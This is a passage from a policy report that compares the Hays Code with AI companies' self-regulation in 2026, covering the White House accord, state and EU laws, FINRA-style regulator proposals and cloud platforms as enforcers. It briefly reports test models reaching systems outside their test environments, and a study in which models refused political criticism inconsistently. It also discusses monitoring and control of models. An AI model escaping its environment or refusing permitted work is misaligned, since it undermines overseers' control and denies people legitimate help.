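The most direct use of the Code as a warning about AI is in the title of Isackson's (2026) essay *Is Anthropic Drafting AI’s “Hays Code?” — Part 1*. According to its summary, the essay criticizes a debate split between predictions of doom and companies that claim to be crafting ethical AI. It also rejects the behaviourist psychology on which, in Isackson's view, AI ethicists rely, and calls for a redesign of the relationship between people and AI. In *Is Anthropic Drafting AI’s “Hays Code?” — Part 2*, according to its summary, Isackson questions Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about the company's use of the word "reward". Both summaries are about how a company shapes and describes its model rather than how an industry avoids regulation.

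In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute make a more developed case about the same company, without mentioning the Hays Code. In January 2026 Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to have. Klaassen and Schroeder object to the name because under a state's constitution different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, whereas Anthropic does all three and can revise the text when it likes. They ask what recourse a hospital or university would have if a revision changed how Claude behaved in the middle of its work. They also note that, according to a company spokesperson, models supplied to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

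This is close to Pickford's complaint about Breen's office, including the suspicion that the rules differ for important customers. But the document covers only one company's models, whereas a film producer who disliked Breen's ruling could not take the film to a rival office with the same access to theatres.

A possible counterpart to industry policy appears in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. The Board asked ten commercial language models from six companies to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 percent of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of those about countries that restrict it. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply.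 Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models then criticized Donald Trump or King Charles.

The Oversight Board compares AI companies with social media and search companies, not film studios, but the pattern resembles the single beds that British censors imposed on American films. In both cases, one country's restrictions affected what people elsewhere could see. The motive is less clear for the AI companies. Breen's letters record whom he was trying not to offend, but the Board used only a few prompts and could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, attempts to make the models safe or a deliberate choice to avoid offending governments.

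## Where AI companies resemble the studios and where they do not

AI companies have already made written promises, but they have nothing yet like Breen's office. The most important document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

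The signers committed each company to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

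Published accounts of the accord's terms mention no penalty for a breach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

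In December the companies agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each will form its safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each also aims to have its board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

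Two other arrangements are looser. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major US developer except xAI belongs to it, but that membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority or government oversight. Six countries and ten companies, not including Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 are now mostly of historical interest.

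The writers on AI governance cited below take their analogies from finance, nuclear power and aviation. The comparisons with film are this report's own inferences from the Code's history.

### The threat of regulation

State boards were already censoring films when the studios wrote the Code, and AI companies also face state regulation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

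The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

The companies are already hiring auditors, which Illinois will require them to do in 2028. Thalberg's committee did something similar in 1927 when it compiled its list from what censors already cut. In both cases the voluntary rule added little to what some government would have required anyway. But the film boards had to approve each film before anyone could show it, while these three state laws mostly require companies to disclose, report and submit to audits. A $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size. *Trump's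 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

The federal threat is harder to judge. According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation the federal government's official response to a run of safety failures, and a government that endorses self-regulation is not threatening to replace it. Yet *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the same government acted abruptly after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Anthropic had temporarily lost the use of a finished product, while the bills the studios faced had nearly always failed.

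The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may also give the voluntary promises some force. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others could turn safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. If so, a company that announced an audit but never carried it out might face a claim of deception. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, so he would be deciding whether to enforce promises that companies made to a body he helps lead.

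The public pressure on AI companies also differs from the pressure on the studios in 1934, when the Catholic bishops settled for a private code. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI development. AI companies could not satisfy that demand by appointing someone to enforce their own rules more strictly, as the studios did with Joseph Breen.

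### What could do the work of the theatres

Competition makes a penalty as necessary for AI companies as it was for the studios. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas reports that OpenAI, under the same pressure, spent less time testing before release. MGM faced a similar choice with *Red-Headed Woman*.

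Access to cloud computing is probably the closest equivalent to the studios' theatres. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of controlling AI models in use, such as filtering their output or cutting off a customer. The ratings show how useful each control would be under four arrangements, which differ in who does the enforcing:

| Who enforces | Central | Supporting | No use | Impossible |
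|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One government, within its borders | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation is the weakest approach. Companies are best placed to advance only one control on their own, exposing a model's written reasoning, because their systems differ too much for a law to standardize it. The three impossible controls all require proof of what a model is or what it did, and a trusted outside party must certify that proof.

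Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier but acknowledges that accredited auditors could raise the rating. The accord's auditors might raise it, although each company hires its own. The ratings are one researcher's judgments and leave out controls on training.

Cloud platforms could play the role that theatres played for the studios, because their operators can see and refuse any request that passes through them. Google's cloud service already logs prompts and answers for 60 days for some of Anthropic's models, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy. Like the five largest studios, Google makes its own product and owns an outlet that a rival uses. But the studios used their theatres to enforce the Code by agreeing to refuse uncertified films, and the accord has no equivalent agreement for uncertified models.

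An agreement of that kind might break antitrust law. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. Even so, companies would probably find it easier to defend sharing test results than keeping a competitor's model off the market. The MPPDA's lawyers worried that even a fine could raise antitrust problems.

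Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that meet approved standards. This would not require a new law, so it could start sooner than measures that do. It would matter most to companies that want federal contracts, and much less to those that sell mainly to consumers.

Insurance looks weaker. Private insurers of US nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, Thomas notes, while a single airliner is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. The government has to insure the larger nuclear losses. Insurers eventually improved their customers' cybersecurity, but only after decades of failure and mainly by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates. Frontier developers need someone to work out the best precautions against new dangers, and insurers have little data to do this with.

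A licence requirement would be at least as strong a means of enforcement as the theatres were. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the day the agency opens. But this is the kind of government regulation that the studios wrote the Code to avoid.

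### A private regulator under federal supervision

Several proposals for regulating AI companies fall between government licensing and voluntary commitments. They are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because they cannot trade securities otherwise. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar them, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

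Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind for AI in an essay of July 14, 2026. At first, developers would voluntarily give it new models to test up to 30 days before release. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would pay for it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. If testing revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

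Days later, by Thomas's summary, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The accord that followed in September was much lighter and left each company to hire its own auditor.

In its voluntary phase, Hassabis's body would resemble Colonel Joy's office in the 1920s, which could advise producers but not stop them. Thomas's own version would have more power than Breen's office but also be under more outside control. Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only a handful of models reach. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. If the body failed to write an adequate rule on request, its federal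 supervisor could impose one.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that self-regulatory bodies do not stay private. In 1934 Congress largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. The SEC also used informal pressure.

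Frazier thinks the Constitution supports the same conclusion. Congress cannot give coercive power to a private body without close public supervision, but that supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier would instead create several specialized private evaluators, each under an agency that knows its field, and the government would decide whether to punish a company or block a model.

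Thomas's article, published two weeks earlier, is not a direct reply, but it does address political control. Thomas argues that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency that regulated AI directly would be subject to politics. A private board whose members the president could not remove would provide some independence. Thomas would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules and let the courts settle disputes.

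Frazier's history is persuasive that power tends to shift to the federal government. It is less clear that this counts against the regulatory model, since Frazier concedes that gaps in the private bodies' performance justified some of the federal takeover. Someone who mainly wants safe AI models might welcome the shift. The Code had the opposite problem, because no public authority supervised Breen.

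### Inspecting a film and inspecting a model

Breen's staff could watch a whole film before anyone else saw it, and the film would be the same in every theatre. No one can test a model on everything users will ask of it. Its abilities can also grow after the test. Ansari notes that a model can do more when it spends more computation on each answer or gains access to other software, and that someone can remove its safeguards by retraining it.

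A model can also do harm before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed that models being tested reached systems outside their test environments. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but the company found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure led it to search its records.

A check 30 days before launch would come too late for incidents like these. The accord's controls are better suited to them because they cover training as well as use, and Thomas wants examiners to audit the whole process, including models that a company uses only internally. The closest film equivalent is script review, which let Breen raise problems before filming began. However, a script, unlike an unreleased model, could not harm anyone while it was under review.

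AI inspectors have one advantage over Breen, because a developer or cloud platform can monitor a model after release and withdraw or restrict it. The PCA had no comparable way to see how a film affected its audiences.

Outsiders also need to know what the inspectors are looking for. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), from a group of advocates, asks Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. It objects to a confidential process. The MPPDA also kept its enforcement rules secret in 1930, which made it harder for the public to see how weak they were.

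### Open-weight and foreign developers

Independent and foreign films became a serious problem for the Code only after the *Paramount* ruling. AI companies face a similar problem from the start in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own hardware, without going through a cloud platform. Ansari expects these models to approach the abilities of the best closed ones, which would leave a growing share of AI use outside the platforms' control.

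Thomas would make US companies that offer these models responsible for them. Cloud hosts could not provide a foreign model unless the private regulator had certified the US version. A public registry would list open-weight models that had passed safety tests, and a company using one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual would get around the rules, but expects them to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

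Certifying AI services might be enough to limit harms that grow with the number of users. It would not stop a small group from using an uncertified service to help with a cyberattack. An uncertified film, by contrast, could reach a large audience only through public screenings, which everyone knew about.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas defends this as normal in other industries and necessary for security, since examiners would handle secret tests of cyber and biological risks. Domestic newcomers could more fairly repeat Pickford's complaint that large companies write rules to suit themselves. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. This is plausible for frontier developers, but less so for a small company that has to test and vouch for an open-weight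 model it did not make.

### How much failure is tolerable

Even if the Code failed on the notorious one percent of films before 1934, it would still be a success by most standards. The studios could tolerate four years of weak enforcement before they strengthened it. An offensive film might upset its audience and embarrass the industry, but a theatre could stop showing it the next day.

Some AI failures are like this, including most offensive or mistaken answers, but others might not be. In the prospectus that Basu cites, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Thomas argues that regulators have to act before harms of that kind occur, because no court could compensate the victims and the company responsible might be unable to pay. A one percent failure rate would be far too high if a single failure could be catastrophic.

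Higher stakes also give AI companies a stronger reason to watch one another, since a disaster at one could lead to regulation of them all. In this respect they resemble nuclear operators more than film studios. But nuclear operators began watching one another only after Three Mile Island, and AI companies cannot assume that they would have as much room to learn from their first major accident.
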